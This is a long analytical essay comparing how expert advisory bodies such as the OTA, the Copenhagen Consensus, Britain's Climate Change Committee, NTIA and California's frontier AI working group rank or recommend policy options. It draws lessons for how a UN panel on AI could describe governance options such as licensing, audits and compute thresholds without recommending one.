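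A board of twelve legislators oversaw the office, with equal numbers from each party and each chamber. It decided which full assessments the office could begin and approved them before publication. A party-line vote would tie six to six, so neither party could approve a report alone.

Warner (1984) describes the rest of the procedure in *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The office completed 15 to 20 full assessments a year, at an average cost of $500,000. Each had an advisory panel, usually of 12 to 20 people from different backgrounds, and as many as 100 outsiders might review a draft. The staff decided which criticisms to accept. Even Warner thought that these checks, as a whole, were as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies.

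In the office's early years, critics on the left called it a rubber stamp for the White House, and a Republican congresswoman left its board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept it out of controversy. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) reports that by 1991 a joint project of two Washington think tanks found that both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because of "its efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues".

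In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber uses the OTA to show how an institution's structure shapes how its experts behave. Experts who work for a president have one employer and may do well by supporting his policies. The OTA worked for many committees and both parties, and an angry majority could abolish it, so neutrality was a survival strategy. Staff members could have opinions as long as they had good reason to keep them out of the reports.

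Ressa makes a similar argument for the UN panel, since she wants a report that rival governments can all use. Bimber's explanation is encouraging in one way, because incentives are more reliable than good intentions. But an office that tries not to offend either party may also leave out true statements that one of them dislikes.

### The missile defence paper

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that would remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The OTA commissioned the physicist Ashton Carter to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could provide such a defence. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote that it should not serve as the basis" of public expectations or national policy.

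The technical argument relies heavily on countermeasures. A missile is easiest to hit while its engines are burning, and the American MX burns for about three minutes. Studies for the Defense Department found that a missile of similar size could burn out in under a minute if it carried a quarter less payload, and that it would do so inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot reach it. Cities are also so fragile that a defence has to be almost flawless. If the Soviet Union had launched 8,000 warheads and the defence had stopped 99% of them, 80 would have got through.

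Carter treats imperfect defences differently. He describes six purposes they might serve, such as protecting American missiles from a first strike, and eight side effects, such as the end of a treaty limiting missile defences. He calls their wisdom "controversial" and says that to decide, policymakers would need a precise goal, an assessment of whether the technology could meet it, and an analysis of the side effects. This part is conditional and reasonably even-handed.

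The sentence about national policy makes a recommendation, because it says what policy should not rest on. Carter could have written that a perfect defence was extremely unlikely and that any policy depending on one would probably fail, and Congress would have learned just as much. Carter's actual wording resembles the 2026 safety report's statement that developers "should not release" open-weight models without evaluating the risks, and both findings could have been stated without "should".

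The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, citing errors. Gibbons sent it to three outside experts. They supported it, and he did not withdraw it. Warner complains that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, and that Carter had links to a campaign group opposed to Reagan's programme. The complaint about the experts is hard to assess, since experts who think an idea won't work will be unsympathetic to it. Carter wrote that his judgment appeared to be the consensus among informed specialists.

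Warner's point about procedure is stronger. The study was a "background paper", which did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking. According to its preface, it is not a full assessment. But Gibbons read long passages to a Senate committee, and a senator and several commentators cited it as the office's own verdict. The paper's careful description of its status was lost as soon as other people began to use it, as also happened in the news items about the AI safety report.

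Warner wanted the board to approve every publication. Members who supported the programme could then have blocked the paper with a tied vote, and Congress might have spent billions without learning that the main goal was out of reach. The board had already ordered a full assessment, which came out in 1985 with Carter on its advisory panel. The Office of Technology Assessment followed it with a more technical study, *SDI* (1988).

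### Why Congress closed the office

Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, warned in 1984 that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office by taking on such partisan subjects. Congress closed the office in 1995. Republicans had won both chambers the year before and wanted to cut spending, starting with Congress's own.

Writers disagree about why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes the office as known for "bold pronouncements" and blames a political grudge. Cato Unbound says the office's neutral course made it an easy choice for budget cutters, and quotes Bimber's observation that it had a less formal role in policymaking than Congress's other agencies. Congress could lose the OTA without changing how it passed a budget or a law.

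Missile defence alone is unlikely to explain the closure. Republicans already controlled the Senate in 1984, and the office's budget still rose from $14.84 million that year to $15.55 million the next. Some members may have held a grudge for a decade, but they also needed colleagues who did not mind losing the office. Its neutrality may have contributed to that indifference, since a report that gives both sides useful facts without favouring either will satisfy many readers but give few of them a reason to defend it.

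That doesn't make neutrality a bad strategy. The office lasted sixteen years after Gibbons took over, and it would hardly have done better under a Republican Congress if it had openly supported Democratic policies. But the UN panel faces a similar risk, because it depends on a few governments and a foundation for its money. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Manila could all find a report usable and still be unwilling to fund the next one.

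## Bodies that ranked options or recommended one

The IPCC and the Office of Technology Assessment left readers to decide which option was best. Other advisers put the options in order themselves, or name the one they prefer. A common way to produce an order is to score every option on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight that reflects how much the criterion matters, and add up the results:

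S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

The *x*s are an option's scores and the *w*s are the weights, which add up to 1. The option with the highest total, S, ranks first.

### How the weights decide the order

Suppose an adviser has to rank three measures for a minister: licensing AI developers, independent audits, and a duty to report serious incidents. She gives each measure two scores from 0 to 10, one for how much it reduces risk and one for how little it hinders innovation. The scores here are invented.

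| Measure | Risk reduced | Low cost to innovation | Total if risk has a weight of 0.8 | Total if risk has a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Independent audits | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The order reverses even though the scores stay the same. Licensing and incident reporting tie when risk has a weight of 7/12, or about 0.58. Two advisers who agree on every fact will rank the two measures differently if one sets the weight above 7/12 and the other sets it below. No experiment could settle their disagreement, because the weights reflect what they care about.

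Values can also enter through the choice of criteria and scales. Leaving out a criterion gives it a weight of zero. This adviser, for example, has ignored whether licensing would protect large companies from smaller rivals. Stretching a criterion's scale has the same effect as raising its weight, so readers need to know what a score of 10 stands for to interpret the weights.

Even adding up the scores involves a judgment, because it assumes that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A minister who wants a measure with no serious weakness may not accept that. She might well choose audits, whose lowest score is 6, while licensing has a 2 and incident reporting a 4. Yet audits don't come first at any weight. When the other two tie, they each get about 6.1 and audits get 6.

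If the adviser publishes her scores, the minister can at least recalculate the ranking with different weights. Equal weights, for example, give incident reporting 6.5, audits 6 and licensing 5.5. If she publishes only the final ranking, the minister can't rely on her factual assessments without also accepting her value judgments.

### The Copenhagen Consensus

In 2004 Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist famous for arguing that environmentalists exaggerate, brought eight leading economists to Copenhagen and asked them how the world should spend an extra $50 billion. Specialists wrote papers proposing projects, other specialists criticised the papers, and the panel ranked 17 proposals, mainly by their costs and benefits. Controlling HIV/AIDS came first, followed by vitamins and minerals for malnourished people, freer trade, and malaria control. The three climate proposals, which were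 two carbon taxes and the Kyoto Protocol, came last.

Much of the dispute over this result concerned discounting, which is how economists compare benefits that arrive at different times. At a discount rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth

B / (1 + r)ᵗ

today. The table applies two rates to two invented projects, each of which costs $1 billion now.

| Project | Benefit | Value today at 1.5% | Value today at 5% |
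|---|---|---|---|
| Disease control | $3 billion in 10 years | $2.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Cutting emissions | $20 billion in 100 years | $4.5 billion | $0.15 billion |

At 1.5% the climate project is the better of the two. At 5% it is worth less than it costs.

William Cline, who wrote the climate paper, used a discount rate of about 1.5%. Economists often calculate this rate with the formula r = δ + ηg. Here δ is how much less people's welfare counts because they live later, g is how fast incomes grow, and η is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Cline set δ at zero because he saw no reason to care less about people for being born later. With η at 1.5 and growth of 1% a year, the rate is 1.5%. Someone who uses the same η but sets δ at 2% and expects growth of 2% gets a rate of 5%. Later events will show whether a growth forecast was right, but δ is an ethical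 choice and η is at least partly one.

Critics of low rates reply that people can earn more than 1.5% on ordinary investments. If investing $1 billion at 5% would leave people a century from now with far more than spending it on the climate project would, investing it seems kinder to them. But governments rarely set the money aside for a hundred years, so those people may get neither the investment nor the lower emissions.

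The panel's view was closer to the critics'. Cline's figures showed benefits greater than costs, but the panel thought all three climate proposals would probably cost more than they were worth.

The discount rate doesn't fully explain the ranking, though. Thomas Schelling, one of the eight economists, later said it was misleading to put climate change at the bottom. The panel had been offered only drastic proposals, and he would have ranked a more modest one higher. Robert Mendelsohn, whom the organisers had chosen to criticise Cline's paper, worried that climate change had been set up to fail. The next ranking, in 2008, partly supports them. Research into low-carbon energy came 14th out of 30, while cutting emissions without such research came last. So climate change's rank depended heavily on which climate measures the organisers listed.

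The panel's ranking is also hard to reproduce. Each economist ranked the proposals separately, and the panel combined the rankings by taking the median. Readers could look up the estimated costs and benefits in the papers, but they couldn't see how each economist had weighed them.

### A committee with a goal set by Parliament

Britain's Climate Change Committee is an independent body that Parliament created in the Climate Change Act 2008. It recommends carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's total emissions over five years. In February 2025 it advised a limit of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, or 107 million tonnes a year. In a statement to the Commons, the minister described this as a cut of about 87% from 1990 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government adopted the figure, and according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026), Parliament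 passed it into law on 24 June 2026.

The committee recommends one number for the budget, so it isn't an honest broker. But its advice assumes that Britain wants to reach net zero by 2050. Parliament has put that goal into law, so the committee doesn't have to decide how much climate change matters compared with hospitals or defence. Someone who thinks the goal is a mistake can reject the budget without disputing the committee's calculations.

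This division of labour is not strict, because the committee helped to choose the value on which its later advice depends. The committee recommended the 2050 goal at the government's request, and Parliament adopted it in 2019. The politicians made the decision and answer to voters for it.

The goal also doesn't determine the budget. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year in 2040 and has to reach zero in 2050. It will emit 500 million tonnes over the decade if it cuts steadily, or 750 million if it waits five years and then cuts twice as fast. Both routes meet the goal. To choose between them, an adviser has to weigh the cost of cutting now against the risk of having to rush later, and decide how much to ask of motorists, farmers and airlines.

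For the latest budget, the committee reduced these judgments to one "balanced pathway". Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), a summary of a parliamentary hearing, says that MPs asked about the shift from several scenarios to one and whether the assumptions on aviation and new technologies were credible. A single pathway is easier to turn into law, but an MP who would accept slower cuts in flying and faster ones in heating will find it harder to see how that would affect the total.

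In the Climate Change Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law*, the committee's chair, Nigel Topping, "warmly" welcomed the vote and urged the government to speed up electrification. A member of the UN's AI panel would be in trouble for speaking like this. Topping can do it because Parliament has already set the goal and asked his committee how to reach it.

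No parliament has legislated an equivalent of net zero for AI, such as a maximum acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe, so an AI committee on the British model would have to wait for a goal or choose its own.

### Rating 27 AI measures

The closest thing to a ranking of AI mitigations is a survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. It asked experts how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk that the EU's AI Act mentions: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

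Three measures did best on both questions. The ranges show how the share of experts who thought a measure would be effective varied across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |

Nearly two thirds of the experts included audits among their ten measures. A list of priorities contained these three measures and five others: protection for whistleblowers, company structures such as risk committees, risk limits that trigger an immediate halt, filters on model inputs and outputs, and outside checks on how companies run their tests. At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

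The results depend on who answered. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts, whom they found through influential papers, recommendations from colleagues and their own professional networks. Only 76 completed the survey, which was long and went out in August. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who replied (six people). About 80% of respondents were academics or staff of non-profit organisations. Three of the six authors, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. A sample with more engineers from AI companies might have ranked the measures differently, though that doesn't make these experts wrong.

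The order of the top options is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. Even if the 76 experts had been a random sample, a figure of 66% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between 62% and 70%.

Uuk and colleagues drew up their list of measures from published proposals, and one criterion for including a measure was that some companies already used it. Before the main survey, 15 people at a conference had rated an earlier list of 37 measures. The final list of 27 dropped "preventing capability jumps", under which companies would not release models far more capable than any existing one. This was the closest measure on either list to a general limit on the pace of development. The final list also left out licensing and liability because it covered measures that AI companies can take. When asked for other suggestions, several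 experts proposed fines and liability for damages, and some wanted to restrict open access to models above certain risk thresholds. Nobody rated these ideas, so they could not appear among the priorities.

Even with a fixed list, Uuk and colleagues had to choose a way to combine the four risks. More than half the experts supported each of their eight priorities for every risk. This rule favours measures that help with all four risks. It would exclude a measure that prevented most biological attacks but did nothing about discrimination, even though a government that mainly fears biological attacks would want to know about it.

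Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required every measure, that companies implemented each one properly, and that a capable regulator oversaw them. This made the measures easier to compare, but it made those that are hard to enforce look better than they would in practice. The survey also left out costs almost entirely. In the scoring formula, this amounts to giving cost a weight of zero, which would put licensing first in the earlier example.

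Uuk and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that an expert who thinks a measure would work may not want it adopted. But they also write in their summary that "effective regulation should mandate" reporting and independent oversight. The survey can't support that recommendation, because the drawbacks of an effective measure can outweigh its benefits.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later survey of 272 experts, also moves from findings to advice. It ranks AI risks, and the experts considered weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, concentrated power and false information among the most important. Although it doesn't compare mitigations, it concludes that reducing the risk "requires governance instruments", such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance.

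### Choosing to monitor open-weight models

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, weighed costs when it compared three policies on open-weight models in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). President Biden had ordered the report in October 2023, asking for recommendations as well as an assessment of the models' risks and benefits. NTIA received 332 public comments.

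The government could restrict the release of weights, monitor the models and prepare to act, or accept and even promote openness. The report describes how each policy might work, then gives arguments for and against it.

Restriction could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, mandatory staged release, or government approval before release. It might make biological weapons harder to build and slow down rival countries. It might also hold back safety research, drive investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and allow narrower action later, but it would cost public money and burden small companies. Leaving the models alone would burden developers least, but the government would learn less about the dangers and might have to pay for the damage.

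NTIA recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open release were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks of open release substantially outweighed the added benefits. NTIA also acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this.

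The evidence didn't settle the question either way, so NTIA decided it by assigning the burden of proof. Its report says that restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk". Readers who disagree can see exactly which step they reject. The Centre for Future Generations would put the burden on developers, and could accept every finding in the report while recommending the opposite.

NTIA justifies its choice by arguing that banning open models would stop researchers from gathering the evidence that a later decision would need. But its report also contains the best argument against that choice. Restrictions work best before a dangerous capability appears in an open model, and NTIA concedes that the evidence to justify them may arrive only after such a model exists. Someone who thinks a missed danger would be far worse than a false alarm will not want to wait for that evidence.

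In its comparison, NTIA gives considerably more space to the arguments against restriction than to those for it. Even so, a minister would learn more about restrictions from these few pages than from the 2026 safety report, because NTIA had to describe the policy to explain its reasons for rejecting it.

The agency was less careful in its publicity. NTIA (2024) announced the report in a press release headlined "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", which is more favorable to open models than the report's own conclusion.

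### What the United States has done since

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his AI Action Plan encouraged companies to publish open models. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers of the most capable models before release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Developers who take part give the government access for up to 30 days, and officials use secret tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide which models qualify. The order rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licensing system, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

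Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported that these and other companies published an open letter in July against "premature restrictions" on open weights. The White House framework for testing AI models exempted open models when officials presented it to companies on 4 August. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, wrote that officials were considering including them, and nine days later PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to do so. Outsiders couldn't easily check whether the framework covered open models, because it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

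*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a US approach that combines technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American competitors, without an outright ban.

This roughly matches NTIA's advice on restriction and partly matches its advice on monitoring. Its report says that tests of the best closed models give early warning of what open models will soon be able to do, so there is some reason for a framework to cover only closed models. But NTIA also wanted the government to decide which open models should be tested before release and to publish the results where possible, and a secret framework that exempts open models does neither.

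The report may have had no influence on these decisions. A different administration made them, partly because of competition with China, and it would probably have favoured open models anyway.

### California's working group

California's advisers went about halfway towards a recommendation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed what Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* calls "strict mandates" on advanced AI. He then asked for advice from a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and issued its final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*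 (2025).

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out principles under the motto "trust but verify". They favour making companies disclose more about their safety practices, letting outsiders check those disclosures, protecting whistleblowers, and setting up an incident reporting system. For deciding which developers a law should cover, they consider training computation the most attractive cost-based measure, but advise combining it with others.

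The California group declined to argue for or against any particular bill, so its report doesn't say whether Newsom was right to veto SB 1047 or what penalty a company should pay for hiding an incident. The 2026 safety report similarly rules out "specific" policy recommendations. But the California group openly gave general advice, while readers of the safety report have to work out whether a sentence about what developers "should not" do is advice.

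Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection fit the group's advice. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he had drawn on the group's work.

The dates support him on some provisions more than others. Wiener added the transparency rules in July 2025, a few weeks after the final report. But his bill already protected whistleblowers before the draft report came out, and it included a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that had appeared in SB 1047. The final law doesn't require independent audits, although the group had favoured outside checks. The report seems to have supported ideas Wiener already liked and given Newsom a respectable reason to sign a milder bill than the one he had vetoed, but nobody can say what would have passed without it.

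Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, an author of the survey of 76 experts and a member of the writing group for the 2026 safety report, so these sources are not independent of each other. All three discuss outside assessment and incident reporting, and some of that agreement may reflect the views of a fairly small circle of researchers.

### Ranked and unranked advice compared

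Advisers who recommend something usually have to reveal more of their values. The Climate Change Committee names its goal, and NTIA says who bears the burden of proof. The 2026 safety report describes company frameworks at length and licensing not at all. That choice also depended on values, but the report doesn't explain it. There are exceptions, though. The Copenhagen panel published a clear ranking without the weights behind it, and the IPCC's chart of emission cuts states the two standards it uses even though it recommends nothing.

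Critics can dispute a specific step in a ranking, as economists did with Cline's 1.5% discount rate. Someone who thinks the 2026 safety report neglects licensing cannot do this, because the report gives no argument against licensing. But a ranking is no better than an unranked list at revealing what its authors never considered. Schelling could object that a modest climate proposal was missing only because he knew the subject well enough to imagine one.

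Governments' later actions varied widely. British climate advice became law in 16 months. California passed a statute that resembles its experts' advice, and the US government has not restricted open weights. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes risk assessments, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which were the top three measures in the survey, although companies had promised versions of all three before the survey. The IPCC's reports also preceded major agreements, but very little government action can be traced to the Office of Technology Assessment's reports.

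These cases differ in too many other ways to show whether recommendations work better. British law requires the government to consider the committee's advice and to explain why if it sets a different budget, which would give even mediocre advice some influence. The California group reported to a governor who had asked for help with a bill. The IPCC answers to almost every government in the world, and no single one of them can put its findings into effect. There are too few cases to separate the effect of making a recommendation from the effect of having a client who wants an answer.

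The evidence on trust is even thinner, since nobody seems to have measured how much trust any of these bodies lost by taking a position. Many people who distrusted Lomborg on climate change also distrusted the Copenhagen ranking, but he had that reputation before the ranking. The Climate Change Committee's case is more worrying for advisers who make recommendations. Only a handful of MPs voted against the 2008 act that created it. By October 2025 the Conservatives, who had written net zero into law in 2019, were promising to repeal the 2008 act. According to ekavc's *Thinking through the UK's seventh carbon budget*, Conservative peers also tried and failed to attach a statement of regret to the new carbon budget in June 2026.

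The Conservatives mainly object to the cost of net zero, so they might have turned against the policy no matter who had advised on it. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment after 23 years even though it had stayed neutral. The Climate Change Committee has lasted 18 years so far, and its supporters can point to seven carbon budgets in law to show its purpose.

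## Describing policy options without recommending one

On 20 February 2026, soon after the second safety report came out, Yoshua Bengio told a panel at the India AI Impact Summit that a step was missing between the report's evidence and a political decision. He said scientists, economists and social scientists could set out "reasonable options for policymakers" and describe what they expect each one to lead to. The options would include the choice to "do nothing", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Bengio said policymaking involves tension between different values and interests, and that scientists "shouldn't make those choices".

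This would go further than the report does now. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the report, spoke on the same panel. She thought the report had done well to stay within its mandate, but also praised it for ending its sections by "making some nods to policy". But a minister can learn from a nod only which subjects the writers consider important, not what she could do about them or what it would cost.

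Bengio's proposal leaves open which options count as reasonable. A pause in AI training may seem reasonable to someone who expects a catastrophe and absurd to someone who doesn't, so whoever lists the options needs a way to handle that disagreement.

### Experts as map-makers

The most developed version of the idea comes from climate research. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) describe experts as map-makers who chart several routes and show where each leads, and policymakers as navigators who choose among them.

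In a more familiar arrangement, politicians set a goal and experts look for the best way to reach it, as Parliament and the Climate Change Committee do in Britain. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think this is a mistake, because people can't tell whether a goal is worth having until they know what reaching it would involve. They take this idea from the American philosopher John Dewey, who judged proposals by their practical consequences. Their model works roughly like this:

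1. Experts and the people affected by a problem work out what the problem is. If they can't agree, they write down the rival versions.
2. They identify goals and ways to reach them, and combine these into several "pathways".
3. They work out what each pathway would lead to, including delayed effects and effects on goals that nobody had listed.
4. They return to the goals, and may add one, drop one or change how much each matters.
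5. They publish the pathways. The public then debates them and policymakers choose, which is no longer part of the assessment.
6. After a government has acted, researchers find out what happened, and the next assessment starts from there.

In one hypothetical example, a government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, so it taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy. Energy companies respond by burning crops for fuel. The air gets cleaner, but clearing land for the crops releases greenhouse gases, and food prices may rise. The government now has to add food supply to its goals, and it might reconsider the 2°C limit.

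The same could happen with AI. Suppose a government plans to license developers so that it can examine every model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The assessors find that universities can't afford the licences, so only a few large companies would keep building these models. The government had not thought to list academic research among its goals. Once it does, it may decide to require licences only from developers of the most capable models.

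Experts can report that a government's goal would raise food prices without saying that the government should give it up. Questioning goals in this way may seem to give experts more power than Bengio wanted them to have, but Edenhofer and Kowarsch leave the weighing of goals to democratic procedures.

### The choices behind the map

Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argued in 2017 that experts cannot leave value-laden decisions to policymakers. According to Hicks's review of *Exploring Inductive Risk*, the book that contains their chapter, they criticise both Pielke's honest broker and the map-maker model, which rely on this division of labour. Havstad and Brown think "choice amplification" makes it impossible, because nobody can find a way through all the potential pathways without making value-laden decisions.

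Suppose a government is considering seven measures, such as licensing, audits and compute thresholds, and can make each one strict, mild or absent. There are then 3⁷, or 2,187, possible packages. If an assessment describes five of them, the minister who reads it never sees the other 2,182. The writers can't leave it to her to shorten the list, because she would have to read all 2,187 descriptions first. So when they choose which five to describe, they also make many of the choices they meant to leave to her.

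Edenhofer and Kowarsch saw this danger. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving policymakers and other interested groups in choosing the pathways, and ensuring that the pathways reflect opposing political views. A philosophy thesis, *Climate science advice and values* (2024), agrees with the critics that the model fails to defer the choice, but argues that empirical research on such participation could help fix some of the model's problems.

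Defenders of the mapping approach can best reply by letting political groups choose which packages to describe. Most of the 2,187 packages have no supporters, and a minister can safely ignore a package that nobody would defend. If five groups with different politics each name two packages, the writers have at most ten to describe, and every group can find its favourites among them. The writers still make value judgments in describing each package, but Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that all findings involve values. They say only that their method could make assessments "less prescriptive".

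The reply has limits, because somebody has to invite the five groups, and poor countries and small organisations may not have the staff to take part. No group will propose an option that no one has thought of yet. Havstad and Brown are therefore right that experts can't defer every choice, but experts defer many more choices when they let rival groups name the options than when they draw up the list alone.

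### Five proposals for the UN panel

Charting pathways with outside groups may be too much for an AI assessment, at least at first. Tucker and colleagues, who criticised how the UN panel chose its topics, propose changes to the way it works:

1. The panel should publish its method for assessing evidence, selecting priorities and reaching conclusions when members disagree.
2. It should publish records of how it writes each report, including meeting summaries and its responses to expert comments.
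3. It should show disagreements, with the grounds for each position, and use consistent language for the strength of the evidence.
4. It should publish every member's interests, along with the amounts and conditions of donations. A permanent committee should manage conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside.
5. Donors should pay into a common fund, so that no government's money supports a particular report. The panel's scientific work should also be separate from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy role.

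The panel could publish its method, records and disagreements without anyone's permission. Tucker and colleagues leave it to the UN's member states and Secretariat to make the changes to interests and funding.

These are good proposals, but they mostly concern trust in the panel. The panel could adopt all of them and still leave out the option of government approval for new models, although it would have to explain how it chose its topics. It could involve governments, as the map-makers want, and still be protected from its donors if governments can propose options in public but have no control over the text.

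### Safeguards for the text

If the writers published a rule for including options, readers could see why some are missing. The rule might cover every measure that some government has already adopted. It would have required the 2026 safety report to describe approval before release, because China has required something similar since 2023. It would still have left out legal limits on the pace of AI development, which campaigners wanted but no government had imposed. To correct for this, the writers could also include any proposal that a certain number of outside groups submit, and list what they rejected and why. They should publish the rule before they choose the options, because otherwise they could write it to fit a list they already had.

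The IPCC tried something similar for its 2001 report, inviting governments to help frame the questions. According to Mahony, the process was fairly improvised and involved only a few governments.

**A compulsory "do nothing" entry** would give the minister something to compare the other options with. *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos, 2023) illustrates this with a simplified example about the barrier that protects London from floods. If the sea rises by less than 30 centimetres, the existing barrier is good enough. If nothing is done, a rise of 30 to 70 centimetres leads to damaging floods, and a rise of more than 70 centimetres leads to catastrophic ones. Doing nothing is therefore a policy with several possible outcomes, like any other.

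For AI, the entry would have to explain what happens without a new law. Victims can still sue, and many developers test their models anyway. If companies would have tested six of ten dangerous models voluntarily and a law raises that number to eight, the entry should attribute only the additional two to the law.

Roussos also points out that the list of options changes as the analysis proceeds. In his example, officials can't design a taller barrier until scientists have estimated how far the sea will rise. Assessors should therefore settle early how they will choose which options to include, but leave the list open until late.

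Using the same template for every option would prevent lopsided descriptions, such as the 2026 report's table of mitigations, which gives a drawback only for red lines. The template would also help with untried laws if it had separate entries for "not studied" and "studied, but no benefit found". It wouldn't stop writers from splitting company practices into six options while treating licensing as one.

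**Recorded dissent** would tell readers where the experts disagree and how many object. Readers of the UN panel's report know that its members disagree on some points, but not whether one member or nineteen objected to a finding. Without the numbers, they can mistake one objector for half the panel. Members from some countries may not want to oppose their government's policy in public, so the panel could publish their reasons for dissenting without their names.

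Experts who disagree about values can present their perspectives side by side or try to integrate them. Bschir and Lohse favour integration in *On Elephants and Octopuses*. Presenting the perspectives side by side seems better for an assessment that makes no recommendations, since integrating them probably means deciding how much each one counts.

Review by people who favour different policies would catch mistakes that the writers all share. Bengio told the summit panel that everyone is biased, including him, and that scientists need a group who can catch each other's biases. But a group is unlikely to notice a bias that all its members share. Nelson said at the same event that "some sort of guardrails and regulatory regime" had to come next, and none of the other speakers argued for doing nothing. They may all be right, but a "do nothing" entry would be better if someone who favoured that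 policy had checked it.

The reviewers should have a narrow task and no veto. Supporters of licensing could say whether the entry gives their best argument, and opponents could say whether it gives their main objection. The Office of Technology Assessment's outside reviewers had no veto either.

Declared interests help readers decide how much to trust the writers. Tucker and colleagues compare how three other bodies handle them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the most public approach. According to a note under their article, its publisher has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the UN panel. Readers can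 take this into account, although it does little to explain the article's criticism of the panel's funding.

A financial disclosure form doesn't show what an expert believes, and someone who has campaigned for licensing as a volunteer may have nothing to declare. Douglas, in *The Rightful Place of Science* (2021), wants experts to disclose their value judgments too, so that the public and other experts can hold them to account. An AI panel could list the policies each member has publicly supported. Bengio's entry, for example, would include the 2023 letter calling for a pause. But disclosure only warns readers about a slanted passage, while a good reviewer might get the writers to change it.

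### One entry, on compute thresholds

An entry on compute thresholds could look like this:

| Heading | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|
| How it works | A law places duties, such as testing and incident reports, on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. |
| Goal | To identify models that may need closer examination |
| Current use | The EU (above 10^25 operations) and California (above 10^26) |
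| Reasons to expect a benefit | Training computation roughly tracks general ability. Developers can calculate it in advance, and most companies fall below the threshold. |
| Evidence of results | None yet, because the laws are new. Nobody has shown that thresholds fail either. |
| Cost | Developers pay for tests and paperwork. Taxpayers pay for a regulator. |
| Main drawback | A threshold misses small but dangerous models, and it covers more harmless ones as training runs grow. |
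| Ways to reduce the drawback | Let the regulator add models below the threshold, and review the number regularly. |
| If the government does nothing | Existing law still applies, and developers decide which models to test. |
| Main disagreement | Some people would base duties on test results, and others would rely on liability. |

The entry states the goal that thresholds serve without recommending anything. A minister who read it would know the case for thresholds, which the 2026 report's chapter on risk management leaves out. The entry still contains judgments. For example, someone had to decide which drawback was the main one, and a small company might have said it was the paperwork.

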